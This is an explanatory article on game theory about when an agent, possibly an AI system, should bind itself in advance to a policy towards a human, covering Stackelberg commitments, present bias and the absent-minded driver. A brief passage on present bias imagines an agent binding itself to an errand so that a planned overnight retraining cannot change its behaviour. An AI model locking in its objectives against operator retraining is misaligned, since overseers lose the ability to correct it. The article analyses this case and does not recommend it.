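# When an Agent Should Commit in Advance to a Policy Towards a Human: Deterministic and Repeated Games

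## What committing to a policy means

In game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, a commitment is a restriction that one party places on its own later choices. It is binding if that party cannot undo it and the other party can observe it. A company that signs a fixed-price contract is committed in this sense, and so is a robot with two buttons, each permanently wired to one task.

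Giving up options can help someone who is dealing with another party, because that party may behave differently once it knows which options are gone. Someone who acts alone, with aims that stay the same, cannot gain by giving up options.

An agent, which may be an AI system, interacts with a human over many steps. The agent maximises its own value, which could be profit or the human's welfare. At the start it can commit, which means binding itself to one policy for the rest of the interaction, or it can decide each step as it comes. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective that rises with the human's power to reach goals. They argued that a robot (their word for the AI system) with this objective should commit at the outset if it can.

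### States, actions, policies and value

A state is a full description of the situation at one step, for instance "the human has just pressed button 1". In every state, each party has a set of actions to choose from, such as pressing a button or carrying out a task. The chosen actions, together with chance, determine the next state.

Heitzig and Potham give an example with only a few states. A robot can do task A or task B but does not know which one a human wants. The human has two buttons. The robot can immediately do A or B, commit to doing A if the human presses button 1 and B if the human presses button 2, commit to the reverse, or pass. If it passes, the human may press a button, but the robot remains free to do either task.

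A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation that can arise. For example, the robot's policy could be to do A after button 1, B after button 2, and A if the human presses nothing. This policy is pure because it specifies one action for each situation. A mixed policy may instead specify probabilities, such as a 90% chance of doing A after button 1.

The value of a policy is the total payoff that the agent can expect from it, with later payoffs counting for less:

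V = E[U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …]

Here U₀ is the payoff now, U₁ the payoff one step later and so on, and E is the average over everything random. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each payoff once for every step it is delayed. A payoff of 1 at every step for ever is worth 10 if γ is 0.9, and only 2 if γ is 0.5. So a patient agent with γ = 0.9 would give up 5 now to secure 1 at every later step, which is worth 9 to it. An agent with γ = 0.5 would refuse, because the same stream is worth only 1 to it.

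### Best responses, equilibrium and backward induction

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) contains a small game that illustrates most of the remaining terms. Schelling drew it as a diagram without numbers or a story. The version below adds both and keeps his order of preferences. A customer has agreed on a delivery slot with a firm's scheduling software, which is the agent. The customer can keep the slot or move it to a more convenient hour, and the agent can deliver or cancel.

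| | Software delivers | Software cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Customer keeps the slot | agent 2, human 1 | agent 0, human 0 |
| Customer moves the slot | agent 1, human 2 | agent 0, human 0 |

The human's best response is the behaviour that gives them the highest reward, given what they believe the agent will do. A customer who expects delivery in any case does best to move the slot, which gives a reward of 2 instead of 1.

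A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each of which is a best response to the other. "Move the slot" and "always deliver" form one: the customer would lose by keeping the slot, and the software would lose by cancelling. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, calls a Nash equilibrium a complete prediction, and it does cover what every player will do, but a game can have more than one. Suppose the customer decides first and the software replies. Then "keep the slot" and "deliver if the customer keeps the slot, cancel if not" are also a Nash equilibrium. The customer keeps the slot for fear of a cancellation, and the software loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out.

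Backward induction removes this second equilibrium. It solves a game from the last move to the first, assuming that each player does what is best for itself at every move. The agent delivers if the customer has moved the slot, because it gets 1 by delivering and 0 by cancelling. It also delivers if the customer has kept the slot. The customer foresees both replies and moves the slot, so the agent gets 1. "Always deliver" is therefore the agent's uncommitted policy, meaning the one it would follow without a commitment.

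If the same customer orders every week, the table above is the stage game and the series of weeks is a repeated game. A policy in a repeated game can depend on what happened in earlier weeks, for example "deliver, unless the customer moved last week's slot". The discount factor sets how much next week's payoff counts relative to this week's.

### A fixed policy and a fixed action

Committing to a policy is different from committing to an action. In the delivery game, the software can commit to either of two actions, and neither commitment helps it. If it commits to deliver no matter what the customer does, the customer moves the slot and the software gets 1, the same as without a commitment. If it commits to cancel no matter what the customer does, it gets 0.

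Now suppose the agent commits to the conditional rule "deliver if the customer keeps the slot, cancel if not". The customer gets 1 for keeping the slot and 0 for moving it, so they keep it. The agent gets 2 and never cancels. The rule stays fixed for the whole game, but the agent's action depends on what the human does. Schelling made the same observation about his diagram, that a player who commits to an unconditional choice gains only what moving first would give, which in this game is nothing.

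In some games, committing to a fixed action is enough. In Schelling's model of ordinary bargaining, two parties must settle on one of two deals, each party prefers a different one, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first party to commit to its preferred deal gets it, because the other can then only accept that deal or get nothing. If both commit to their preferred deals by mistake, there is no deal.

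### Announcements and private plans

Suppose the software merely displays a notice that it cancels moved orders, and the customer moves the slot regardless. Cancelling would now cost the agent 1 and bring it nothing. A customer who can work this out will ignore the notice. As Schelling put it, someone who makes a threat of this kind has no incentive to carry it out, before the event or after. (He set aside cases like "I will fight if attacked", where the speaker would do it anyway and only has to say so.)

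His best-known remedy is a bet. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so won't persuade the seller, but the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who sees the contract knows that he will not pay it. The commitment is still vulnerable because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

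A private plan also falls short because the human doesn't know it and so can't act on it. In the two-button example, the robot might pass while secretly intending to answer button 1 with A and button 2 with B. The human can't tell the buttons apart, so Heitzig and Potham model the human as pressing either one with probability one half, and the human gets the wanted task half the time. If the robot has openly committed to the same rule, a fully rational human knows which button to press and gets the wanted task every time.

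For a policy to be a commitment, the human has to learn of it before choosing. This is easy to overlook because game theorists often treat a whole policy as one decision. Von Neumann, as Myerson recounts, reduced games played over many moves to a single stage in which the players choose complete strategies simultaneously. Nobody in that single-stage game sees the other's strategy before choosing, so choosing a complete strategy is not a commitment there, though it can look like one.

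### Schelling and Strotz

Two economists worked out the idea separately in the mid-1950s. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that it came to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, not the book itself. He spent five years working on the Marshall Plan and foreign aid before he could do anything with it. His 1956 essay is about situations where more for one side means less for the other, and its central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

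The tactic also works between parties who are not adversaries. Schelling pointed to a corporation's legal right to be sued. A firm that nobody can sue cannot make a convincing promise to repay, and so cannot borrow. Like the borrower's commitment, the two-button robot's works because it helps the other party.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described a person who binds their later self because that self will weigh present against future differently and would otherwise abandon the plan. He gave the example of having his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so. An agent with a constant discount factor has no such reason to abandon its plan, so any gain from commitment must come from its effect on the human's behavior.

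### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments in favour of committing tend to slide between three statements:

1. Binding oneself to the uncommitted policy is no worse than leaving it open.
2. Some commitment is no worse than leaving the policy open.
3. A particular, named policy is the best one to commit to.

Claim 1 implies claim 2, since the commitment in claim 2 can be to the uncommitted policy. Neither implies claim 3. Claims 1 and 2 compare committing with not committing, whereas claim 3 compares the named policy with every other policy the agent could commit to, and the human may respond differently to each. So even if the agent provably loses nothing by committing to its uncommitted policy, it might gain more by committing to a different one.

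In the delivery game, the agent gets 1 whether it makes no commitment or commits to "always deliver", so claims 1 and 2 hold. Claim 3 is false in this game if the named policy is "always deliver", because committing to the conditional rule brings 2. The policy a player commits to can differ completely from what he would do if he were free. In another of Schelling's games, the player who commits has to make a threat and a promise together, binding himself to answer either move by the other side with the opposite of what he would otherwise choose.

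Claim 1 can also fail. Suppose an agent has secretly decided to hide in the left of two sheds, and a human can search only one. The agent does worse if it publicly commits to that plan, because the human then knows which shed to search.

The distinction matters for a proposition in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper that it is optimal for the robot to commit to "the optimal pure policy" straight away. In their proof, they define this as the policy the robot would follow after not committing. They then assert both that committing to this policy is at least as good as not committing (claim 1) and that it is at least as good as committing to anything else (claim 3). In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) restate the result in the stronger form, naming the pure policy that would be best for the robot in the game without commitment. The delivery game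 is not a counterexample to their theorem, because their robot values the human's power and the delivery software does not, but it does show that the second inequality needs its own argument.

### The order of work

The first question for any agent is whether the human reacts to what the agent is going to do. If the human would behave the same way regardless, a commitment cannot help the agent by changing what the human does, and most of the analysis does not apply.

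If the human does react, the value of committing is the value of the best policy to commit to minus the value of the uncommitted policy. In the delivery game this is 2 − 1 = 1, so the software should give up at most 1 to be able to bind itself. In a large game the difference may be infeasible to calculate, which makes a general theorem attractive. Anyone using such a theorem has to check that its proof covers the case at hand, including how much the human knows, and whether it supports claim 3 or only claim 1.

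This reasoning assumes that the commitment will hold and that people will respond to it as calculated. The house buyer's bet, worth $4,000 on paper, became worthless once the third party released him from it. Schelling also acknowledged that the seller in his example might be so angry about the bet that he would keep the house out of spite.

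## When the human behaves the same whatever the agent plans

Suppose the customer in the delivery example never considers what the software might do. They move the slot in three weeks out of ten, when something comes up, and keep it in the other seven. "Always deliver" then brings the agent 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 a week on average. The conditional rule "deliver if the customer keeps the slot, cancel if not" was the best policy to commit to when the customer responded to it. Here it brings only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, because the threat to cancel doesn't deter the customer and the agent has to carry it out whenever they move the slot.

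The agent can treat a human like this as part of the environment in its calculations. Their behaviour can depend on what has happened so far, but not on the agent's policy. Suppose another customer moves the slot every week until the software cancels one order, and keeps the slot from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering every week is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Cancelling the first order and delivering every week after that is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18. So the agent will cancel the first order even without committing to it in advance.

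### Why committing gains nothing

Write h(b | s) for the probability that the human does b in state s, and T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that state s′ follows when the agent does a and the human does b. The agent can merge the two:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ h(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over everything the human might do.

Since h does not contain the agent's policy, P stays the same whatever the agent plans. States, actions, payoffs and fixed transition probabilities together make up a Markov decision process. Its solution satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

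V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

In words, the best value available from state s is the maximum, over the agent's actions, of the immediate payoff r plus the discounted best value of the next state. The proof that commitment makes no difference has four steps.

1. No policy is worth more than V*(s) from state s. With one step left this is obvious, because V*(s) is then the largest payoff on offer. If it holds with n steps left, it holds with n + 1: any first action brings r plus γ times something that averages at most V*, and V*(s) is the largest such sum. (If the interaction never ends and payoffs are bounded, those after step n count for at most γⁿ times a fixed number, which shrinks to nothing.)
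2. Let π* be a policy that picks a maximising action in every state. By the same induction, π* is worth exactly V*(s) from every s. So a single policy is best from the start and from everywhere else.
3. Any other plan that is best at the start also stays best in every state it reaches. Suppose it reaches s at step t with probability q > 0, and some other continuation from s would be worth δ more. Switching to that continuation would raise the plan's value at the start by γᵗqδ, so the plan was not the best one.
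4. An agent that decides as it goes solves the same equation in each state, expecting to do the same later. It gets V*(s₀) from the starting state s₀. So does an agent that commits to π*.

The gain from committing is therefore V*(s₀) − V*(s₀) = 0, and committing to anything worse than π* loses the difference. All three claims about commitment hold in this setting if the named policy is π*. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a plan time consistent if the agent never reaches a point where it would prefer a different continuation. They cite as well known that, for an agent with perfect memory, a plan is time consistent exactly when it is optimal. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that such an agent can never do strictly better by randomising, so it doesn't need a mixed policy.

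The proof uses five conditions:

- The agent's preferences stay the same, so that a gain of δ at s is also a gain as seen from the start.
- It discounts exponentially, meaning by the same γ at every step.
- It remembers what has happened, so that it can tell which state it is in.
- Its model is complete. Every piece of news that might arrive belongs to some state, and the policy can respond to it.
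- The payoff r(s, a) does not depend on what the agent will do later, a condition that fails for Heitzig and Potham's robot.

### Present bias

Suppose the agent counts everything after today at half its value, however far off it is. A piece of work would bring a loss of 6 tomorrow and a gain of 8 the day after. Today the agent values the work at ½ × (−6 + 8) = +1, so it plans to do it. Tomorrow the loss is immediate and only the gain is halved, so the agent values the work at −6 + ½ × 8 = −2 and drops it. The agent ends up with 0, but would get 1 by today's valuation if it could bind itself today, so it should give up anything worth up to 1 for the chance to do so.

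Economists call this present bias. With a constant discount factor, doing the work tomorrow is worth γ(−6 + 8γ) when valued today and −6 + 8γ when valued tomorrow. The two values always have the same sign, so the agent either does the work (if γ is above 0.75) or never plans to.

The commitment leaves the agent 1 better off by today's valuation but 2 worse off by tomorrow's. A change of objective has the same effect. If an operator will retrain the agent overnight, and an errand is worth 3 under the old objective and −1 under the new one, then binding the agent to run the errand serves the old objective but works against the new one. These values don't determine which valuation should count in either case.

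### The absent-minded driver

The proof fails if the agent forgets, even if its preferences never change. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a man plans his drive home before he sets out. To get home he must take the second exit from the highway, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

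If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every exit, which gets him to the motel. If he can randomise afresh at each exit, continuing with probability p, his expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Randomising helps because the same p applies at both exits and so enters the formula squared. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows more generally that choosing well under imperfect recall is equivalent to maximising a polynomial in the action probabilities. If the agent can never face the same situation twice without recognising it, the payoff is linear in the probabilities used at each situation, and some pure policy does at least as well as any mixed one.

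Now the driver reaches an exit. He knew that he would, so he has learned nothing about the road. But a driver with p = 2/3 reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so the chance that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he can reset p for the rest of the journey, the value of doing so is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

which is largest at p = 1/3. It equals 1.8 there, against 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3, so he wants to change his plan. Yet a driver who used 1/3 all night would average 1, no better than always going to the motel. The only plan that he would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, and from the bar that is worth 32/27, or about 1.19. On this reasoning, the power to bind himself to p = 2/3 is worth 4/27, or about 0.15.

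Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency, because the driver at one exit decides only what to do there and has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to leave his plan and would gain nothing by binding himself to it. He still needs the plan, because indifference gives him no reason to continue with probability 2/3 rather than any other.

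Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, went further and argued that a well-formulated problem never lets the same decision point occur twice on one path. He split the driver into two agents, neither of whom controls the other. Piccione and Rubinstein, replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), object that Gilboa's game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues. Its average payoff is 2, which the forgetful driver cannot achieve. They also ask why a driver should believe he is changing his mind only this once, when he will soon face an identical situation with the same reasoning powers. They don't claim to have resolved the paradox, and in their original paper they find neither assumption about the other exit universally valid.

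Later work has not brought agreement. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, found that the answer depends on how someone who may face the same situation twice should form beliefs about which occasion this is, and on whether a choice matters only through what it causes or also as evidence. Both questions are disputed, and the four combinations of answers give four different solutions. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, conclude that the driver should continue with a probability of about 0.53. They argue that this choice is time consistent and that only this choice protects the driver from a series of bets that would lose him money for certain. Evaluated from the bar, however, it has an expected payoff of about 1.28, slightly less than the maximum of 4/3.

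People do change their plans in this situation. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, had 144 students set probabilities for a series of road maps by filling an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". The students then made 144 separate decisions, too many for most of them to keep track of, with each map coming up twice. On the map with the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, one group planned to continue with a probability of 78% but chose 44% when acting. The probability of continuing was lower when acting than when planning on all ten maps where theory predicts a conflict, in all four versions of the experiment.

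The students were probably acting on hunches about where they were and not on anything like the calculation above, even though the 44% is close to the 4/9 chance of continuing in the plan that the driver would never revise. The 44% averages two very different behaviours. Participants chose 84% when they guessed that they were at the first exit and 32% when they guessed the second. Choices also followed guesses in a version where the computer assigned the exits at random, so that a guess could contain no information.

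*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that imperfect recall like the driver's matters for AI agents, and that, unlike with a human, it is clear what such an agent will remember. If the designer has a choice, giving the agent memory is better than having it commit in advance. A driver who could remember passing one exit would get 4, while the best commitment gets him 4/3.

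### News that the policy leaves out

A robot that commits to a policy in advance can use later information only if the policy depends on it. Suppose the robot can do task A, which is worth 5, or task B, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or −2, and it will learn B's value tomorrow. If it commits today to a single task, it chooses A and gets 5. If it waits, it does B when B is worth 10 and A otherwise, for an average of 7.5. It also averages 7.5 if it commits today to the rule "B if B turns out to be worth 10, otherwise A". Committing today therefore loses 2.5 only if the policy ignores what the robot will learn.

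Zhang, Durfee and colleagues (2016), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*, studied a robot that makes a promise to a user while it is still learning what its own rewards are. It might promise to have a gate open at step 4 with a probability of at least 0.5. By their definition, the robot keeps this promise if it follows a policy that achieves that probability as judged from the starting state, even if bad luck leaves the gate closed at step 4.

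They compared three ways of planning under a promise:

- The robot plans in advance for every change its beliefs might undergo. It then never has an incentive to depart from its policy, as in Bellman's case, but the computation soon gets out of hand. A problem with a 3 × 3 grid, three rocks and six steps already produces about 100 million belief states.
- The robot plans once, using the rewards it expects at the start, and sticks to the result whatever it learns.
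- The robot plans again whenever its beliefs change, choosing only among policies that fit what it has done so far and still keep the original promise.

Zhang and colleagues proved that replanning does at least as well as the locked policy and no better than planning for everything. They also simulated a Mars rover that explores rocks and has promised to leave the area on time. Replanning raised the rover's total reward from 7.50 to 15.41 in one small problem and from 28.00 to 53.58 in the largest, where computing time rose from 8 seconds to 55.

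However, the locked rover was a weak baseline. The rover earned 1 point for every step it stayed in the area, and in three of the four problems the locked rover's score equals the average number of steps the promise allowed. It seems to have earned nothing from the rocks, so almost any use of what it learned would have raised its score.

*Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) gives an example that shows why the promise is judged from the start instead of being renewed at every step. A robot promises to reach state D in two steps with a probability of at least 0.8. If chance takes it to state C after one step, no plan from C reaches D with that probability. If the promise were renewed at every step, the robot would then have broken it through bad luck alone.

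Such promises restrict only the parts of the policy that the user relies on, so the agent gives up less flexibility than it would by fixing the whole policy. They are useful when the user plans around them.

### Resolve or binding

The present-biased agent could pay someone to hold it to tomorrow's work, or it could do the work without that commitment. Whether a rational agent can do the work without being held to it is an old dispute.

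Strotz, and later the economist Peter Hammond, thought that an agent should predict its later choices and plan around them. In this approach, called sophisticated choice, the agent picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out, and binds itself where it can. Piccione and Rubinstein describe Strotz's method as treating the person at each decision point as a separate self who can't control the later ones. In the example, today's self knows that tomorrow's self will refuse to work, so it either pays for a binding commitment or gives up on the work.

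The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan and then carrying it out because one has adopted it. His main argument is that resolute agents do better. If binding itself reduces an agent's outcome by 0.4, the sophisticated agent ends up with 0.6 by today's valuation, whereas a resolute agent does the work without binding itself and gets 1.

The other side replies that tomorrow the agent will face a choice between −2 and 0, and that its earlier plan changes neither number. Hammond held that a choice should depend only on the consequences still open. If resolve works by making the agent value consistency at more than 2 points, then its preferences have changed and there is no longer a conflict. Otherwise the agent is acting against its own preferences. McClennen rejected the premise. He held that having adopted a plan can itself be a reason to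 act, so a choice made within a plan differs from the same choice made without one.

McClennen's case is stronger for the driver than for the present-biased agent. The driver wants the same thing all night, and he does worse on average if he revises his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein have doubts about the paradox, but they regard commitment to the plan made in the bar as obviously the right rule. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz thinks the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan, although the value he puts on it changes on the road. In the bar he would sell the trip for 1.5, but at an exit he values it at 1.6 and would refuse that price. The present-biased agent, by contrast, loses 2 by tomorrow's valuation if it sticks to the plan. Saying that it benefits from resolve assumes that today's valuation is the correct one.

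In software, the difference between resolve and binding depends partly on how the program is built. A program that stores its plan and never recalculates behaves resolutely. If nothing can rewrite the stored plan and others can inspect it, the program also has a binding commitment. Inspection matters only if the human responds to the policy.

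## When the human responds: one simultaneous move

A firm's software can handle an order quickly (Up) or carefully (Down). A customer can place a small order (Left) or a large one (Right). Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. The firm gains 1 more from quick handling than from careful handling, and 2 more from a large order than from a small one. The customer wants the handling to suit the order, because quick handling ruins large orders and careful handling makes small ones arrive too late.

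| | Left: small order | Right: large order |
|---|---|---|
| Up: quick handling | agent 2, human 1 | agent 4, human 0 |
| Down: careful handling | agent 1, human 0 | agent 3, human 1 |

Without a commitment, the software handles the order quickly, because that brings it 1 more than careful handling whatever the customer does. The customer can work this out and places a small order, so the software gets 2. If the software binds itself to careful handling and the customer knows it, the customer places a large order and the software gets 3. It loses 1 by handling the order carefully but gains 2 from the larger order. As in the delivery game, only announcing careful handling, without a binding commitment, would achieve nothing.

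*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the same game with each of the agent's payoffs lower by 1. The calculation is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that sets its output before its competitor does. Game theorists use "leader" for the party that commits (here the agent) and "follower" for the party that responds (the human).

### Committing to a probability

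The agent can get more than 3 by committing to a mixed policy. Let p be the probability of quick handling. The customer knows p, but not how the software will handle this particular order. A small order is worth p to the customer and a large one is worth 1 − p, so they place a large order if p is below ½. The agent then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. If p is above ½, the customer places a small order and the agent gets 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

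| Probability of quick handling | Small order worth to human | Large order worth to human | Human's choice | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | large | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | large | 3.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | large | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 3.5 or 1.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | small | 1.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | small | 2 |

The best commitment is p = ½, which gives the agent 3.5 if the indifferent customer orders large. If they order small, the agent gets 1.5, which is less than it would get without committing. Committing to p = 0.49 removes the tie and lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.01.

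The customer has to see the probability but not the outcome. If the software tossed a coin in public and bound itself to the result, the customer would order small after Up and large after Down. The software would average ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by committing to Down.

Mixing raises the agent's payoff by the same amount that it lowers the customer's. If the agent commits to Down, it gets 3 and the customer gets 1. If it mixes with p = ½, it gets 3.5 and the customer gets 0.5. The total is 4 in both cases, so an agent that weighted the customer's reward equally with its own payoff would have no reason to mix.

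Commitment can also make both sides much better off. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each wants to undercut the other, so in the only equilibrium both claim 2. But if one traveller commits to claiming 100, the other does best to claim 99 and gets 101, while the first gets 97. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) finds that the best mixed commitment in this game gives both travellers the same payoff.

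### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the agent and the human each choose heads or tails. The agent wins 1 from the human if their choices match and loses 1 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities, and each gets 0 on average.

If the agent commits to heads, the human chooses tails and the agent loses its whole stake. If it commits to heads with probability p, it gets 2p − 1 on average when the human chooses heads and 1 − 2p when the human chooses tails. The human picks whichever is lower, so the agent gets −|2p − 1|. It therefore loses 0.2 on average if it plays heads 60% of the time, and breaks even at 50%. Similarly, the agent hiding in one of the two sheds in the opening section can safely reveal that it hides at random, but not where it is hiding.

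Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so whatever one party wins the other loses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the best mixed commitment in a two-player zero-sum game earns exactly the equilibrium payoff. An agent in such a game therefore gains nothing from being able to commit.

### Why a mixed commitment need not lose

Outside zero-sum games, an agent can gain by committing to a mixed policy, and it never has to lose by doing so. To see why, let the agent's policy σ and the human's policy τ form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where either policy may be mixed.

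1. Every action that τ uses with positive probability is a best response to σ. Otherwise the human could do better by dropping it.
2. The agent's equilibrium payoff is an average of what σ earns against each of those actions.
3. So there is at least one of them, b, against which σ earns at least the equilibrium payoff.
4. If the agent commits to σ, b is still a best response. If the human chooses b, the agent gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and the best commitment is worth at least as much as σ.

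The agent can gain from committing even if its policy stays the same. Suppose the agent is software that audits a firm's expense claims. Each audit costs the firm 1, and each padded claim that isn't audited costs it 5. The employee gets 0 for an honest claim, 1 for a padded claim that gets through and −4 for one that is caught. In equilibrium the software audits 20% of claims, which makes the employee indifferent, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The employee pads 20% of claims, which makes the software indifferent, and the firm loses 1 per claim on average. If the software instead commits to auditing 20% of claims and the employee breaks the tie by being honest, the firm loses only 0.2 per claim.

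*On the commitment value* shows that this is typical when both parties use all their actions in equilibrium. In non-degenerate games (those without the ties described below), the agent then strictly gains by committing, unless its equilibrium policy also maximises its worst-case payoff, as it does in matching pennies.

In the audit game, the best commitment is also an equilibrium policy. Conitzer reports the same result for a broad class of security games, in which a defender allocates guards and an attacker picks a target. The result requires that guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. Such a defender can use the same policy whether or not the attacker has studied it. The order-handling software can't do this, because a customer who hasn't heard of the half-and-half commitment expects quick handling and orders small, and the agent gets 1.5.

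### Ties that the agent cannot break

Step 4 of the proof holds only if the human chooses b when other actions are equally good for them. An employee who is indifferent at an audit rate of 20% might pad every claim, and the agent would lose 4.2 each time. Raising the rate to 21% removes the tie, and the agent then loses 0.21.

This remedy fails if no small change makes the human prefer the right action. For example, the agent's payoffs in the order-handling game could stay the same while the customer gets 1 from a small order however the agent handles it, 1 from a large order handled quickly and 0 from a large order handled carefully. Quick handling is still always better for the agent, and the customer is then indifferent between the two orders, so the agent gets 4 in some equilibria and 2 in others. Committing to quick handling leaves the customer indifferent, and any probability of careful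 handling makes them prefer the small order, which is worse for the agent. The most the agent can guarantee itself by committing is therefore 2.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, worked out how far such ties matter. They considered two players with finitely many actions each, where the leader commits to a mixed policy and the follower always chooses a best response. Let l and h be the leader's lowest and highest Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. They proved the following:

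- The leader's equilibrium payoffs under commitment fill an interval from L to H, depending on how the follower resolves ties.
- L is at least l, and H is at least h.
- H is also at least the leader's payoff in any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately advises each player what to do and neither gains by ignoring the advice.
- In non-degenerate games L equals H, so commitment is worth at least as much as the best equilibrium.

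A game is non-degenerate if the other party never has more best responses to a policy than the number of actions the policy mixes. The altered order-handling game is degenerate because the customer has two best responses to the pure policy Up, which uses only one action. In this game, l = L = 2 and h = H = 4. The theorem still holds, but an agent already in the equilibrium worth 4 could lose 2 by committing.

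The theorem's guarantee does not extend to an agent that can make only pure commitments, as matching pennies shows. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. If the agent faces two humans, each human's best response depends on what the other human does, so the proof's method of picking out a single favourable action no longer works.

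### One linear programme per human action

With two actions each, the best commitment can be read off a table. For larger games, Conitzer and Sandholm published a general method in 2006. It takes each human action b* in turn and finds the agent's best policy among those to which b* is a best response. Write x(a) for the probability that the agent gives to action a, and u_A and u_H for the two parties' payoffs. The programme for b* is:

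maximise Σ x(a) u_A(a, b*), summed over the agent's actions,

subject to Σ x(a) [u_H(a, b*) − u_H(a, b)] ≥ 0 for every other human action b,

with the probabilities x(a) non-negative and adding up to 1.

The objective and constraints are linear in x, so standard software solves the problem quickly. If no policy makes b* a best response, the programme has no solution and the method skips it. The best commitment is the solution with the highest value.

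In the order-handling game, let u and d be the probabilities of Up and Down.

- For Left, maximise 2u + d subject to u ≥ d. The solution is u = 1, worth 2.
- For Right, maximise 4u + 3d subject to d ≥ u. The solution is u = d = ½, worth 3.5.

The second value is higher, so the agent commits to half and half. The method assumes that the human breaks ties in the agent's favour. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* says this assumption is unlikely to hold in real applications, so the agent should usually move slightly away from the tie before it commits.

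Solving the linear programmes is far faster than trying out a grid of policies. An agent with ten actions would have about 4.3 trillion mixed policies to check, even if it considered only whole-percentage probabilities. The linear programmes also make the best commitment easier to find than an equilibrium, since no one knows an algorithm that finds an equilibrium quickly in all two-player games.

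Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merged the separate programmes into one. It is the programme for finding the agent's best correlated equilibrium, without the constraints that stop the agent from ignoring the mediator's advice. Removing constraints can't lower a maximum, which gives a quick proof of von Stengel and Zamir's result about correlated equilibria. *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (2024) points out that the separate programmes have the advantage of also giving the agent's best policy for each human response, not only for the winning one.

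The method slows down when the agent doesn't know what the human wants. If there are ten types of customer and each can order small or large, the agent may need a programme for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of responses. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the problem is NP-hard in this case, so there is probably no method that stays fast as the number of types grows.

The agent may also be able to promise payments that depend on the outcome. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies this case. Such payments wouldn't help the order-handling software. The agent gains 0.01 by raising p above ½ by 0.01, but would have to pay the customer 0.02 on average to keep them ordering large.

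### Pure or mixed

The agent's payoff in the order-handling game rises linearly with p while the customer's response stays the same, so the best p is at an end of one of these ranges. Each end is either a pure policy or a point where the customer is indifferent. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this pattern is general. If both parties' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one there is a single best commitment. Either it is pure and the human has only one best response to it, or it is mixed and the human has another best response that would leave the agent worse off.

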